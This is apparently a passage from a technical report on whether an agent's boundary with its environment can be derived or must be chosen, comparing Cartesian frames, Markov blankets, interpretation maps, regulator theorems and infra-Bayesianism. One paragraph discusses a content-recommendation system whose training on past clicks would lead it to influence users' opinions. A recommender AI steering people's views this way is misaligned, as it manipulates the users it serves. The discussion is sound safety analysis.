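The modeller also chooses how much detail the worlds record, which can matter as much as the choice of agent. Suppose the worlds record which rule the thermostat is running as well as the day and the heater. "On" and "on if cold" then lead to different worlds on a cold day, even though the heater is on in both. No option can lead to the same worlds as a second option on cold days and a third on mild days, so the thermostat can no longer observe the day. It could before only because the description left out its internal workings. Any sufficiently detailed physical description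 would have the same effect, so observation in this sense is possible only under coarse descriptions.

Another difficulty is that Garrabrant and colleagues assume the agent's freedom, making free choice among the available options the theory's most basic element. Shah points out that the theory therefore doesn't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, and that it describes agency as it seems from the inside. A finished thermostat will only ever follow one rule, so the other rows of its frame must stand for something else. They might be the rules its designers could have given it, but the frame doesn't specify this.

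Garrabrant was also dissatisfied with Cartesian frames. In Filan's interview *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), he explained that a frame assumes a function from the agent's and environment's options to worlds, when that function should itself be derived. A frame also pairs every agent option with every environment option, so it assumes, as AIXI does, that the agent and environment can be varied independently.

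In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the choice of frame determines whether the twins should cooperate. If one twin is the agent and the other is its environment, the frame has two rows and two columns, and defecting is better in each column. If the program they share is the agent, the frame has two rows and one column, and cooperating is better. *Boundaries vs Frames* presents this sort of dependence as a reason to study boundaries, since dividing the world into agent and environment determines what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently.

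## Agency as relative to an observer's choice

In a Cartesian frame, the modeller chooses where the agent ends, and Shah's example of the atmosphere shows that almost anything can be put in the agent's place. Abel and colleagues defend the stronger claim that whether a system is an agent at all depends on an observer's prior commitments. If they are right, a finding of agency in an AI system would hold only relative to the tester's commitments.

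### Four conditions and four commitments

Abel and colleagues describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. The account they work from requires the system to be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that nobody can check any of these four conditions without first making a choice that the system doesn't determine.

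An observer needs a boundary to check that a system is distinct. Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person holding it, depending on what the person is doing. The observer also needs a set of causal variables to find the source of an action. A bird seems to be the source of its wingbeats, while a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over doesn't seem to be the source of its fall. But Kenton and colleagues had already shown that the choice of variables can determine what counts as a decision.

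Goals are too easy to attribute. An observer could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has the goal of setting the room to 20°, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A reward of zero for every outcome is consistent with any behaviour, since it makes every policy optimal. The observer therefore needs a principle for separating meaningful goals from empty ones. Adaptation raises a similar problem. A working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it follows the same rule throughout, so the observer has to decide which changes count as adaptation.

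The four commitments make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work.

### From several choices to an arbitrary one

Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, but most of their examples show only that more than one is possible. In Bohr's example, the choice is no longer arbitrary once we know what the person is doing, because the activity gives us a reason to count the stick as part of the person or to leave it out.

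Their four claims also differ in scope.

| Condition | What the observer supplies | Where the choice is supposed to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctness | a boundary | nearly all agents |
| Source of action | causal variables | some cases |
| Goal | a principle for recognising meaningful goals | nearly all systems with inputs and outputs |
| Adaptation | a class of changes that count | many systems with inputs and outputs |

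The conclusion, however, covers every measurement of agency, and the argument does not rule out systems that would meet all four conditions, or fail one of them, under every plausible frame. An observer would still need a frame to assess such a system, but any plausible frame would give the same verdict.

In physics, speed is relative to an observer. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and in motion relative to the track. Speed still isn't arbitrary, because a simple rule converts one observer's measurements into the other's, and both observers agree about some things, such as whether two trains collide. To show that agency is relative in the same way, someone would have to find the conversion rule and the facts that hold for every observer. Jiang has done part of this work for the quantities used in reinforcement learning.

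### What moves with Jiang's boundary

In Jiang's tiny problem, two equally common situations pay 1 and 0, and the learner's only function predicts 0.5 for both. The two guarantees differ because this prediction is exactly right if merging the situations counts as part of the environment, but wrong by 0.5 in each situation if the merging counts as part of the agent.

A standard theorem guarantees that the learner's policy will earn, on average, at least

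v* − 2√( C · (ε + ε_approx) )

The best achievable average reward, v*, is 0.5. C measures how well the data cover the available actions, and it is 1 because there is only one action. The error from limited data, ε, is set to zero. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared error of the learner's best function. It is 0 when the merging belongs to the environment, so the guarantee is 0.5. When the merging belongs to the agent, it is 0.25, and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.5, which is uninformative because no reward is below zero. The learner does the same calculation and earns the same reward in both cases.

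To fix this, Jiang analyses the learner without referring to situations it cannot distinguish. The usual assumption is that one of the learner's functions predicts the correct average reward in every situation. Jiang requires only that the function's predictions be correct on average for each policy the learner might adopt, and adds a technical condition that lets the learner find this function by fitting the data. The constant prediction of 0.5 meets both requirements wherever the boundary is drawn, so the new guarantee is 0.5 under either description. Jiang proves a similar result for problems with many steps.

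The analysis also suggests a way to tell which quantities depend on the boundary. The average reward of a fixed policy is the same for every boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy many times without deciding where the agent ends. The value of being in a particular situation does depend on the boundary, because someone first has to define what counts as the same situation. Jiang proves that no algorithm can reliably tell from a finite sample whether the usual assumption holds. If the learner never meets the same situation twice, it cannot distinguish a random reward averaging 0.5 from a fixed pattern of ones and zeros.

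An experimenter could distinguish the two by restoring one situation and replaying it. But they would first have to decide what to restore, which amounts to choosing a boundary. In a video game, they could restore the computer's whole memory, including its random number generator, or only the sequence of screens and button presses so far.

### What "optimal" means after the boundary moves

Jiang lists the optimal policy and its value among the quantities that depend on the boundary. To illustrate one of Jiang's constructions with numbers, suppose a player chooses between two routes and then presses button A or button B. The first route leads to situation A with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.6. Otherwise, each leads to situation B. Pressing the button that matches the situation earns a reward of 1, and pressing the other earns 0.

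A player who can't tell the situations apart should take the first route and press A, which earns 0.9 on average. A player who can tell them apart earns 1 on either route, so both routes are optimal for that player. If the first player tries to learn by copying the second, it can't tell from the second player's choice which route is better for it, and it may learn to take the worse one. Jiang concludes that demonstrations from an optimal expert can be completely useless to a learner that sees less than the expert does.

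In the extreme case, we can place the boundary so that any random environment becomes deterministic, by generating all the random numbers at the start and storing them in the environment's initial state. The optimal policy for this environment may use those numbers, so it is the policy of an agent that knows every random outcome in advance. That standard is mathematically legitimate, but no real learner could meet it.

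These results support part of Abel and colleagues' first claim, because optimality changes with the boundary. They count against any broader claim that everything about an agent changes with it. None of Jiang's quantities measures whether the learner is an agent, but a definition of agency based on whether a system acts optimally will also depend on the boundary.

### A goal to fit any behaviour

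*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) gives a formal counterpart to Abel and colleagues' claim about goals. An observer interprets a system with fixed sets of inputs and outputs by proposing an imaginary environment in which "success" may occur at each step. The interpretation is permissible if the system's behaviour gives the highest possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment. The imaginary environment represents both what the system believes and what it wants.

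They prove that every system has at least one permissible interpretation. If the system's behaviour is deterministic, there is even an interpretation under which that behaviour is the only optimal one. The observer constructs it by assuming that the system will succeed if it does exactly what it in fact does, and that any departure would permanently rule out success. For example, a thermostat stuck on "on" behaves optimally if the observer assumes that switching "off" even once would make success impossible. Random behaviour can never be the only optimal behaviour, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would each do equally well.

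This is a problem for attempts to recognise agents by some special feature of their behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (2018) proposed a way to calculate the probability that a system is an agent, from the point of view of a mechanical observer with given prior knowledge. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle.

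One reply is that the observer's prior can give very little weight to contrived goals. "Do exactly this or lose everything" needs a long description if the behaviour is complicated, whereas "keep the room warm" does not. This seems sensible, but it makes the prior one of the observer's commitments. McGregor and colleagues doubt that the contrived goal would ever usefully explain a real agent. Their framework shows which interpretations are permissible but not which are better, and they suspect that this depends on the limits on a system's memory and computing power. The theorem therefore shows that some goal always fits, but not that all the goals that fit are equally good.

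### Interpretation maps

Behaviour alone may not settle how to interpret a system, but an observer who can also see its internal states has more evidence. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) ask when those states can count as beliefs. They start with a machine whose internal state changes when it receives an input. An interpretation map, ψ, assigns each state a probability distribution over some hidden feature of the world. The observer also supplies a model of how that feature changes and how it produces the machine's inputs.

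The interpretation is consistent if the attributed beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose the machine is in state m, receives input s and moves to state m′. For every value h′ that the hidden feature might now have,

ψ(h′ | m′) = P(h′, s | m) / P(s | m)

The probabilities on the right come from the observer's model and the beliefs already attributed to state m. If the model gives the input zero probability, the rule imposes no requirement.

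One of their examples is a machine that receives two kinds of input and stores only the count of one minus the count of the other. In the heated room, it would store the number of "warm" readings minus the number of "cold" ones. An observer can interpret it as inferring whether a room with a constant temperature is warm or cold, starting from even odds. The table gives the probability this interpretation attributes to the machine that the room is warm.

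| Readings so far | If the model's sensor is right 90% of the time | If it is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| warm | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| warm, warm | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| warm, warm, cold | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Both columns obey Bayes' rule, so both interpretations are consistent. Nothing inside the machine gives us a reason to prefer one over the other. The real sensor's accuracy doesn't rule out either one, because a consistent reasoner can be mistaken. Virgo and colleagues allow that facts outside the machine, such as its designer's intentions, might single out one interpretation.

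The machine's dynamics exclude some interpretations. The ordinary controller, for example, stores only the latest reading. If the room's temperature is constant and the sensor is fallible, a second "warm" reading in a row should make a Bayesian reasoner more confident that the room is warm. But the second reading doesn't change the controller's memory, so the belief attributed to it can't change either. The controller can therefore be interpreted as reasoning about such a room only if it is certain of one answer and ignores all its readings. If the temperature is instead modeled as drawn afresh at each step, only the latest reading matters, and the controller can consistently be interpreted as 90% confident in it.

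The requirement may exclude too much. Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states can have a nontrivial interpretation only if some transitions between states are impossible. If a controller can store the wrong value after any reading, however rarely, no transition is impossible, and an observer can only give it beliefs that never change. Most physical devices make occasional errors. Virgo and colleagues expect similar conditions to exist for approximate reasoning, and real devices would presumably meet those more easily.

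In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) add goals and actions. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the state of the world is partly hidden. The observer also attributes a reward function to the machine, and the machine's output must be the best action given its attributed beliefs. They define an agent as a system together with such an interpretation.

Suppose the controller that is 90% confident in its latest reading values heating a cold room at x, leaving a warm one alone at y, and anything else at zero. After a "cold" reading, turning the heater on is worth 0.9x and leaving it off is worth 0.1y. After a "warm" reading, the values are 0.1x and 0.9y. "Heat when cold" is therefore the best rule as long as neither x nor y is more than nine times the other. Within that range, a controller that cares mostly about comfort behaves the same as one that cares mostly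 about saving electricity. But no observer can consistently attribute these beliefs to a controller that follows this rule and also claim that it values heating a cold room twenty times as much as leaving a warm one alone.

### Every good regulator has a model, even a doorstop

Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's 1970 paper was titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem proved less than the title claims, because it excluded unnecessarily complex regulators. Researchers in artificial life have since built many machines that do their jobs with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) restores the title's claim by changing what it means to have a model. An earlier result in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) required a controller that could observe everything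 it controlled, but the new theorem does not.

The theorem concerns a deterministic agent and a deterministic environment that affect each other through fixed sets of actions and sensor values. An observer picks a "good set" of combined agent-environment states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set has a non-empty subset, called a regulating set and written R, that the two systems never leave once they are in it.

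Suppose the heated room gains one degree per step when the heater is on and loses one when it is off. The sensor reads "low" at 19° or below, "medium" at 20° and "high" at 21° or above. The thermostat's memory changes to "on" after "low" and to "off" after "high", and otherwise stays the same. The observer counts 19° to 21° as good. If the room starts at 19° with the memory at "on", it warms to 21°, cools to 19° and repeats this cycle forever. The four combinations of memory and temperature on this path form a regulating set.

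The attributed beliefs are lists of possibilities, without probabilities. For each memory state x,

ψ(x) = the set of temperatures y such that (x, y) is in R

| Memory | Attributed belief | Next reading | Temperature this implies | Next memory | Next attributed belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | 19° or 20° | "medium" | 20° | "on" | 19° or 20° |
| "on" | 19° or 20° | "high" | 21° | "off" | 20° or 21° |
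| "off" | 20° or 21° | "medium" | 20° | "off" | 20° or 21° |
| "off" | 20° or 21° | "low" | 19° | "on" | 19° or 20° |

In every row, the next belief includes the temperature that the reading implies. It may also include other temperatures, because the theory allows an agent to forget. The beliefs never include a temperature outside the good range, so the thermostat can be said to believe that its goal is being met.

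Virgo and colleagues prove that an agent is a good regulator, with a given good set and regulating set R, exactly when the beliefs defined this way update consistently and always imply that the goal is met. The proof is short because the beliefs contain the same information as R, arranged differently. If no path leads out of R, every temperature that one belief allows must lead to a temperature that the next belief allows.

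The observer chooses which system is the agent and where its boundary lies, which set is good, and which regulating set to use if there are several. The physics of the room doesn't determine that 19° to 21° is good. It doesn't determine that the thermostat is the agent either, because the definition of regulation treats the thermostat and the room almost identically. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) makes a related point about reinforcement learning, where exchanging the sets of actions and observations turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. With small technical changes, the four combinations above also give the room beliefs about the thermostat. At 19° the room is certain that the memory is at "on", and at 20° it is unsure.

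A model in this sense can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues give the example of a doorstop, which has only one state. The theorem assigns it the belief that the world is somewhere in the regulating set, and this belief never changes because the doorstop never does. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with each new clue. Because models can be trivial, machines with no apparent model can satisfy the theorem, but the theorem also can't separate agents from doorstops. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the difference is how closely a system's internal state is intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this.

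### A property of the system or of the perspective?

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that Abel and colleagues make agency depend on perspective, so it can no longer be an objective feature of a system. This would matter for ethics, where people want to know whether a machine or a culture of living neurons could bear responsibility or deserve protection.

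Kagan and colleagues propose a test that sorts systems into three classes by how they process information. Systems in the first class respond to inputs without memory. Those in the second have memory but combine past and present inputs by a fixed rule, and those in the third change the rule itself as a result of their own activity. Only systems in the third class can be agents, though being in that class isn't sufficient.

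The test itself seems to depend on a reference frame. A program that learns by adjusting numerical weights belongs to the third class if the weights count as part of its rule, but to the second if they count as memory that a fixed learning procedure updates. Thermostats are also hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues put classical on/off thermostats in the first class and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between on and off, in the second. The difference may be whether the device remembers its last setting, but then the classification depends on whether that memory falls inside the boundary.

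A better answer to the objection is that a property can be relative to a choice and still be objective once someone has made the choice. Given a boundary and a good set, whether a regulating set exists is a fact about the room and the thermostat. Virgo and colleagues say the choice of interpretation is not arbitrary, because it relies on real patterns in a system's dynamics. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly treats the choices its definition of an agent depends on (a scale, a time horizon and what counts as outside) as part of specifying the theory, and it compares systems only under matching choices.

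*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different difficulty. If it takes an outside agent to distinguish a system from its surroundings, then it takes another to distinguish that agent from its own surroundings, and so on. This regress is a serious problem for the view that observers create agents by looking at them. It is less serious for interpretation maps, because an interpretation is consistent or inconsistent whether or not anyone has thought of it.

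These replies work better for beliefs and goals than for boundaries. Biehl and Virgo begin with a machine whose inputs and outputs are already fixed, and treat picking such a machine out of the physical world as a separate problem. Every machine has at least a trivial interpretation, so requiring consistency alone never rules out a boundary.

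## Whether any derivation avoids a prior choice

Biehl and Virgo leave it to others to pick an agent out of the physical world. The derivations in earlier sections attempt all or part of this. The table lists what each method needs before it can start, what it produces, and what its user still has to decide.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What stays a choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston's blankets | a network of variables, and which of them are internal | the states that separate the internal ones from the rest | the variables, their level of detail, the number of internal states |
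| Critch's boundaries | a complete division of the world, and probabilities for its histories | scores for leakage and for how well a decision rule describes the system | the division, the time step, the tolerance for leakage |
| Beck and Ramstead's algorithm | measurements of many parts over time | a changing label for each part | what to measure, how many objects to allow, the rule for selecting a solution |
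| Natural latents and condensation | probabilities for observations that someone has divided into parts | summaries that different observers would share | the division, the tolerance for error |
| Kenton and colleagues' experiments | interventions on a list of variables and their mechanisms | a graph of decisions, utilities and agents | the variables, which of them are mechanisms, when to intervene |
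| Kosoy and Appel's bridge transform | a program, and hypotheses about physics and computation | which programs the universe runs, and on which inputs | which program is the agent, which hypotheses to consider |

Every method requires some choice, which is not a serious objection in itself because any measurement requires a decision about what to measure. It matters more whether the method's inputs already specify the agent. Critch's formulas, Friston's method and the bridge transform all require someone to identify the agent at least partly in advance.

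Natural latents and Beck and Ramstead's algorithm require no such knowledge, but they pick out gas temperatures and flames as readily as agents. Kenton and colleagues' method does distinguish agents from other things, and it can find that there are none. In one of their examples, X causes Y, Y causes Z, and no mechanism responds to any other. Y is a Markov blanket between X and Z, but the method correctly finds no agent. To find the mouse, however, it needs a variable for the mouse's choice, so it assumes more about the agent than the other two methods do.

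Some of the remaining choices are technical, but they can still change the result. In the leaky controller example, exfiltration was zero because the stored value needs one step to move the switch and another to change the room. If the modeller doubles the length of a step, both happen within one step, and the model no longer records the switch's position in between. Suppose the stored value is equally likely to be "warm" or "cold", whatever the rest of the system is doing, and the switch fully determines the temperature. Exfiltration then rises from 0 to 1 bit, although the device is the same. The tolerance also matters, because the controller's infiltration was 0.034 bits, so its boundary passes if the limit is 0.05 bits and fails if the limit is 0.01.

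### Counting blankets on a chain

Pearl originally used "Markov blanket" for any set of variables that shields a variable from the rest, and "Markov boundary" for the smallest such set. Bruineberg and colleagues note that many later writers use "blanket" for the smallest set, as earlier sections of this report do. Pearl's broader definition makes it easier to see how many candidates there are.

If the heated room loses its heat between steps, six of its variables form a chain:

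temperature → reading → stored value → switch → heater → next temperature

Suppose there are six variables, each directly affects only the next, and every link occasionally fails. There are 64 possible sets, including the empty set. A set can serve as a blanket if removing it leaves at least two groups with no link between them, so that one can be the inside and another the outside.

| Requirement | Number that qualify |
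|---|---|
| The set separates some inside from some outside | 42 of the 64 sets |
| The set separates the stored value from everything else that remains | 7 sets |
| The set does this and has no unnecessary members | 1 set, the reading and the switch |
| The inside can be any unbroken stretch of the chain, with its smallest blanket | 17 possible insides |

Choosing the smallest blanket gives a unique answer once someone has chosen the inside, but it doesn't determine the inside. The stored value is one of the 17 candidates, and the heater is another, with the switch and the next temperature as its blanket. Bruineberg and colleagues make this point against Friston in their reply to commentators.

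Defining a blanket for a system that changes over time also involves a choice. Bruineberg and colleagues list five alternatives to the assumptions Friston prefers, including one of Friston's own.

### Are many boundaries a defect?

Jakob Hohwy argued that the mind begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, because the signals there form a Markov blanket. Clark (2017), in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, replies that in living things the Markov property "picks out neither a unique nor a stationary boundary". Blankets can contain smaller blankets, and they can change during an organism's life. Clark sees this as a merit because he believes that minds can extend into bodies and tools, and that the best boundary to emphasise depends on what a theorist wants to explain.

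A thought experiment by Andy Clark and David Chalmers shows the appeal of allowing several Markov blankets. Otto has mild Alzheimer's disease and relies on a notebook to remember things. Once he consults it by habit, a psychologist studying his memory has good reason to count the notebook as part of the system, but a surgeon operating on him doesn't. Both boundaries can be real, but they are useful for different questions. This is a good defence of having several blankets, though it means accepting that statistics alone don't determine which one to use.

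The philosopher Mark Sprevak defends a similar position in a commentary published with Bruineberg and colleagues' paper. He argues that we should expect any theory of agents to produce several boundaries that cut across one another, because people interested in different kinds of stability will divide the world into different sets of agents. We therefore have to decide what kind of agent we mean before asking where it ends. Sprevak denies that such decisions are merely a matter of convenience, and compares Markov blankets to averages. A person's mean coffee consumption depends on how we represent coffee with numbers, but it is still a fact about that person.

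The result of a comparison can depend on how we represent the things being compared. Suppose one person drinks four 30 ml espressos a day and another drinks two 300 ml mugs of coffee. The first drinks more if we count cups, and the second drinks more if we measure volume. Neither answer is wrong, because the question "who drinks more coffee?" doesn't specify which measure to use.

Sprevak is right that an assumption can settle what we are asking about without being arbitrary, but this doesn't justify every assumption in the table. Friston's choice of eight internal particles in the primordial soup did not reflect an interest in one kind of agent over another. Bruineberg and colleagues note that a different threshold for how strongly particles must be connected would have given more or fewer internal particles.

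Perhaps the agent could make the choice itself. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", arguing that thinking creatures need a causal model of their own boundary to work out what their actions do. Yon and Corlett, in another commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' paper, suggest testing whether people and animals build such models by checking whether they experiment to find out what they control. They also point out that people with psychosis may claim to control things they cannot, or deny actions they performed. An agent can therefore be wrong about its own boundary, which is a reason not to let it decide, although it can be wrong only if there are facts about what it controls.

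### Choosing the boundary with the highest score

If many boundaries pass a test, a theorist can look for the one that scores best on some measure. Some writers on the free energy principle do this by accepting only Markov blankets around systems that minimise free energy, or around those that minimise it most. Bruineberg and colleagues object that this measure doesn't separate agents from other systems, because researchers have also described the Earth's climate and the Watt governor, a device that regulates an engine's speed, as minimising free energy.

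Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, argues that whether blankets are real depends on a more fundamental problem in physics, how to distinguish any system from its environment. A solution to that problem might also supply a better score. Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, proposes one based on work and information. The agent and its environment affect each other only through "ports", and the best boundary is the one that maximises two ratios:

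χ = goal-directed work / information irreversibly processed

κ = goal-directed work / information preserved inside the agent

Fagan calls χ intelligence and κ consciousness, using "consciousness" only to mean this measurable quantity. Irreversible processing loses distinctions between states, as when a memory is erased, and must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. To calculate the work, Fagan compares what happens with what would have happened if the agent's boundary had been passive. The work done by a landslide is therefore not attributed to a nearby system that didn't cause it.

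Fagan treats the boundary as "derived", but also calls identifying it "a fundamental modelling decision". These descriptions are compatible if someone first decides what to calculate and the calculation then determines the boundary. The question is how much that first decision constrains the result.

Suppose a thermostat and a humidity control share a casing and adjust to each other. The figures below are invented and measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

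| Candidate agent | Irreversibly processed | Preserved | Work towards a warm room | Work towards a warm, dry room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat alone | 2 nats | 4 nats | 10 | 10 |
| Thermostat and humidity control | 4 nats | 12 nats | 10 | 24 |

If the goal is a warm room, the thermostat alone scores higher than the pair on both measures, with a χ of 5 against 2.5 and a κ of 2.5 against about 0.8. If the goal is a warm, dry room, the pair has the higher χ, at 6 against 5. The devices are the same, but changing the goal has moved the boundary. Fagan's measure of intelligence counts work towards "externally specified goals", so someone has to supply a goal before finding the agent that is supposed to pursue it.

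When the goal is a warm, dry room, the two scores also rank the boundaries differently. The pair has the higher χ, but the thermostat alone has the higher κ, at 2.5 against 2. Someone would therefore have to decide how to weigh one score against the other.

Ratios like these may also be higher for small triggers than for the systems that control them. Suppose the relay that turns on the heater erases 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, and releases the same 10 units of heating. Its χ is about 14, far above the thermostat's. Fagan also requires a boundary to preserve the distinctions needed for prediction and control, but this might not exclude the relay, which preserves the only distinction it uses.

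Maximising a score therefore moves the choice into the definition of the score. That can still be an improvement. Someone who fixes the type of goal, the scale and the time horizon once, and applies the same score to a thousand systems, makes a few decisions instead of a thousand and cannot adjust the boundary to get the answer they want about a particular system.

Putting a variable on the wrong side of the boundary can also produce a high score. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* measures agency partly by "empowerment", the maximum number of bits that an agent's actions can convey to the later state of its surroundings. The paper checks the measure on two systems that should score zero. In the first, only one action is available, so empowerment is zero even though the system keeps moving. In the second, an external schedule sets the next state and the agent's actions have no effect. Empowerment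 is again zero when the model correctly treats the schedule as external, but it is 1 bit when the model treats the schedule as the agent's action.

In the schedule example, a procedure that searched for the boundary with the highest empowerment would select the wrong model. We can recognise the error because the example specifies what the agent controls. If a timer turns on the heater every morning, we can't tell whether 1 bit of empowerment is a mistake until we decide whether the timer is part of the thermostat.

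### When facts limit the choice

A choice is arbitrary if nothing about the system or the question favours one option over another. The choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is arbitrary but harmless, because we can convert a temperature from either scale to the other without losing information. The choice of coordinates is similar, although some coordinates make a calculation much easier than others.

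Choosing a boundary differs from choosing a temperature scale because facts rule out many boundaries. In the chain of six variables, 22 of the 64 sets separate nothing from anything, whatever the modeller's interests. Converting between boundaries can also lose information. If we know how often the sensor and the controller make mistakes, we can work out how often the whole thermostat heats a cold room. But if we know only that it does so 90% of the time, we can't tell whether the sensor or the controller is at fault. A poor choice of boundary, unlike a poor choice of temperature scale, can therefore hide something that matters.

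Facts can also limit the choice of time step. The simulated world in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* has a phase that alternates between two values. The paper tests whether coarse descriptions of this world behave like stable objects. It runs the simulation forward from each description, then again from the most common result, and checks whether the result stays the same. Over an odd number of steps the test must fail, because the phase ends on the other value. Over two steps, every description fails if the agent can't repair damage, and none fails if it can. The modeller chose to look two steps ahead, but the length of the cycle was a good reason for that choice.

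Kenton and colleagues discuss an example that matters for safety, a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a content-recommendation system for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The predictions would be based on a model of each user's original opinions, and the proposal's diagram seemed to show that the system would have no incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that the diagram leaves out where the predictions come from. If engineers train the predictor on past users' clicks, any change in how people respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and so the system's policy. The system then adapts to the way it influences people, so by Kenton and colleagues' test it is trying to influence them. Two researchers could draw the same diagram and reach opposite conclusions, but they could tell who was right from how engineers built the predictor.

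Facts like these make the modeller's choice less arbitrary, but they may leave more than one option. All 17 candidates on the chain pass the same test, so choosing among them requires a further reason.

### What would vindicate derivation

To show that boundaries can be derived, it would be enough to prove that the choice of inputs to a method makes no difference to the agents it finds. The proof would have to define a class of admissible variable sets without mentioning agents, and show that the method finds the same agents from every set in the class, up to a translation between the variables. The method would also have to exclude trivial answers, such as counting the whole universe or every stone as an agent. Small changes in the time step or the tolerance for leakage should not change the result much.

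Wentworth and Lorell's theorem about natural latents is the closest existing model for a derivation without a prior choice, but it takes the division of the observations as given. A derivation for agents would still have to show that every reasonable division gives the same result, or justify preferring one division without already referring to the agent.

Kenton and colleagues' examples show that the theorem can't hold for every choice of variables. Their actor-critic system contains two agents when the model includes the critic's estimates, and one when it leaves them out. A weaker theorem might still hold, stating that whenever two admissible models disagree, the agents in the coarser model are combinations of agents in the finer one. The actor-critic example seems consistent with this, because the single agent looks like a merger of the two. The thermometer example suggests that such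 a theorem should not require every detail to be preserved. Leaving out a variable changed what counted as the decision or the utility, but each version of the model had exactly one agent.

A single counterexample could refute even the weaker theorem: two admissible models of one system, each with an agent that partly overlaps an agent in the other, and no finer model that explains both. Garrabrant's two ways of factoring the switch and the room have this form, but they describe states, not agents. Nobody has yet shown that this can happen with agents that pass a test such as Kenton and colleagues', or proved that it can't.

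## Whether the boundary dispute explains the incompatible toolkits

Alignment theorists work with histories, causal graphs, latents, frames and sets of distributions, and a result about one of these is often hard to use with another. The single-cause thesis is the hypothesis that most of this incompatibility comes from disagreement about where an agent ends, and so about what an agent is. Even a complete theory of that boundary might not make these formalisms compatible.

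Two researchers see the field's main division as one of aims rather than of where to draw the agent-environment boundary. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, Wentworth suspects that many disagreements with Demski arise because some people want to design an ideal agent and others want to describe the agents that already exist. MacDermott's essay *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* (2023) sorts the literature in much the same way. This difference of aims is a serious rival to the thesis that the boundary dispute alone explains the incompatible toolkits, but there is also a good argument for that thesis.

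### How a boundary could determine the mathematics

A theorist who assumes the boundary can start with a history of actions and percepts. Someone who wants to derive the boundary has to start with random variables that don't yet belong to any agent, because a history already separates actions from percepts. Someone who treats the boundary as a choice needs an object that stays fixed while the boundary moves, such as a set of possible worlds. Each starting object makes some theorems easy to state and others hard.

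| Attitude to the boundary | Basic object | Easy to state | Hard to state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | histories | how much reward a policy loses compared with the best one | whether the agent is the controller or the whole thermostat |
| Derived | random variables | how many bits leak across a boundary | what would follow from an action that never happens |
| Chosen | possible worlds | what the agent can ensure under each boundary | how likely any outcome is |

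A probability distribution alone doesn't determine what would follow from an action that never happens, as with the agent that was certain of the left-hand door. Researchers who start from random variables therefore have to add something, such as the interventions Kenton and colleagues use, before they can compare actions.

This argument is weakest in the last cell of the table, because choosing a boundary doesn't require giving up probabilities. Garrabrant said on Filan's podcast AXRP that he left them out deliberately, to extract the part of independence that doesn't need them. So whether the boundary is assumed, derived or chosen limits which basic object a theory can use, but doesn't fully determine it.

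The thesis makes two predictions. Theories with the same attitude to the boundary should combine easily, and theories with different attitudes should resist translation.

### AIXI and infra-Bayesianism

AIXI and infra-Bayesianism are a good test of the first prediction, because both begin with an agent that exchanges actions and observations with an environment. Kosoy's overview *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and lists five problems with it. AIXI needs unlimited computation, lacks guarantees for particular environments, can value only what it observes, treats its own position in the universe as special, and doesn't help anyone recognise non-ideal agents. Only the fourth problem is directly about the boundary, though the third and fifth are related to it.

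Infra-Bayesianism mainly addresses nonrealizability, where the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. A real agent can use only hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent itself, and the world is too complex for that. Kosoy handles this by letting a hypothesis describe some aspects of the world and leave the rest open. In an interview on AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an endless string of bits in which every second bit is zero and the others could be anything. The hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions that fit this description. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of its members is also a member.

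Suppose the heated room's controller has only one hypothesis about its unit, that it heats whenever it is on during even-numbered days. The hypothesis leaves odd days open. As before, a warm room is worth 1, leaving the unit off is worth 0.4, and cooling a cold room is worth 0. An ordinary Bayesian agent has to assign probabilities for odd days. If it considers heating and cooling equally likely, "on" is worth 0.5 on those days, so it always chooses "on". An infra-Bayesian agent judges each policy by the worst probability distribution consistent with the hypothesis. In the worst case, "on" is worth 0 on odd days, so the agent chooses "off" on those days. The table gives the average daily reward for each policy.

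| What the unit does on odd days | Always "on" | "On" only on even days |
|---|---|---|
| Heats or cools at random, equally often | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Always heats | 1.00 | 0.70 |
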